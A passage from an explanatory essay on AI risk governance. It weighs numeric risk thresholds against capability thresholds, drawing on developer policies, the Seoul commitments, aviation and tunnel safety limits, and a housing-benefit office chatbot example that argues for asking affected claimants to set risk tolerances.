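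In principle they prefer risk thresholds, because these deal directly with the harm that people care about. But testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how much harm will follow. They therefore advise companies to set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

In an invented example, a company decides that its model may add at most £10 million a year to losses from cybercrime, and expects 1,000 criminals to use it. If the model can only write convincing emails, each criminal might steal an extra £5,000, or £5 million in all, which is within the limit. If the model can also find unknown flaws in software, each might steal an extra £50,000, or £50 million in all. The company therefore makes finding such flaws its capability threshold. Any model that crosses it needs safeguards that prevent at least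 80% of the added losses.

When the company builds its next model, it can test for that ability without estimating the losses again. But the threshold is only as reliable as the original guess. If 5,000 criminals used the model instead of 1,000, the emails alone would add £25 million.

### How the leading developers state their tolerance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require stronger security and tighter controls on release once a model crosses a capability threshold, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In 2024, the three companies' policies covered abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, persuasion and acting autonomously, among others. That year, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. OpenAI's "risk thresholds" described abilities,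 and Anthropic's policy referred to an unacceptable level of risk without giving a probability.

An outsider can learn from a capability threshold which abilities worry a developer, but not what probability of disaster the developer would accept. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The wording let them define those thresholds by abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment setting, so a company could keep the promise without publishing any probabilities.

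### The case for and against numbers

The best argument for numbers is that other people can check them. If the housing-benefit office promises "very few" late deadlines, nobody can show that it broke the promise, but if it promised no more than 12 a year, a journalist could count the cases. Koessler and colleagues also share IMDA's reason for setting limits in advance. Numbers let a company compare different dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a larger one.

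A precise risk figure can have little evidence behind it. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through testing alone would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Aircraft engineers can instead estimate the rate from the known failure rates of individual parts. AI developers have little data on past disasters and a poor understanding of why their models fail, so an equally precise figure for a chatbot would be mostly opinion.

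A company that needs a low risk estimate may also find a way to get one. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate for a disaster into stages and asking different experts about each, so that no single person can steer the result. This limits the influence of one biased expert, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the experts share. If a disaster requires five stages and every expert puts the chance of their stage 20% too low, the combined estimate will be about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

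Pass marks on tests avoid this problem because the team measures the result, but the team can still choose an easy test. Suppose the office's chatbot responds safely to 99% of plain hostile prompts and 80% of jailbreaks. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 89.5% and misses the 95% pass mark. If plain prompts make up four-fifths of the test, the same chatbot scores 95.2% and passes. A regulator that set the pass mark but let the company write the test would therefore have little say over how much risk is acceptable.

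The dispute is therefore easier to settle for common failures than for rare disasters. The office can count late deadlines, and should publish a number. A developer worried about biological weapons has no such events to count, so a probability estimate is more useful for showing the assumptions behind it than as a strict pass mark. Koessler and colleagues similarly want risk estimates to inform these decisions, but not determine them until the estimates improve.

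Even with good risk estimates, deciding how much risk to accept would still be a political choice. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a probability of one in a million. A Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations allows one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities don't differ enough to explain a gap that large on technical grounds alone.

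### Asking the people affected

None of the studies discussed so far asked claimants, patients or other affected people to set a risk tolerance for a chatbot. Developers and regulators have mostly had to guess what those people would accept.

To find out what risks people accept, some regulators in other industries look at the risks people already take in everyday life, such as driving. This is a poor guide for the housing-benefit office, because drivers have some choice about whether to drive, while claimants have to deal with the office to get their rent paid. Regulators can also hold public consultations, and Koessler and colleagues give the safety goals that the US nuclear regulator published in 1983 as an example.

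The office could ask a panel of claimants to compare two versions of the chatbot. One would explain deadlines in plain words at any hour, but about once a month it would give a date after the real deadline. The other would show only the official page, which some claimants would find hard to understand. The panel could then say how many late dates they would accept in return for the plainer answers. They would need to hear what a late date can lead to, preferably from someone who has faced eviction.

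If the office chose 20 panel members at random, and one person in 200 was in acute distress, there would be a 90% chance that the panel included nobody in that position. The members might then accept a risk that falls mostly on people outside the panel. The office should ask debt advisers to help it recruit people who have been through a crisis, and give their views extra weight on deadlines and emergencies. This has a precedent in the American oil and gas industry, where facilities have to meet stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

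If the panel wants a limit that the office can't afford to meet, the office should publish the panel's figure next to its own and explain the difference, so that the elected councillors responsible for the office can overrule its managers.
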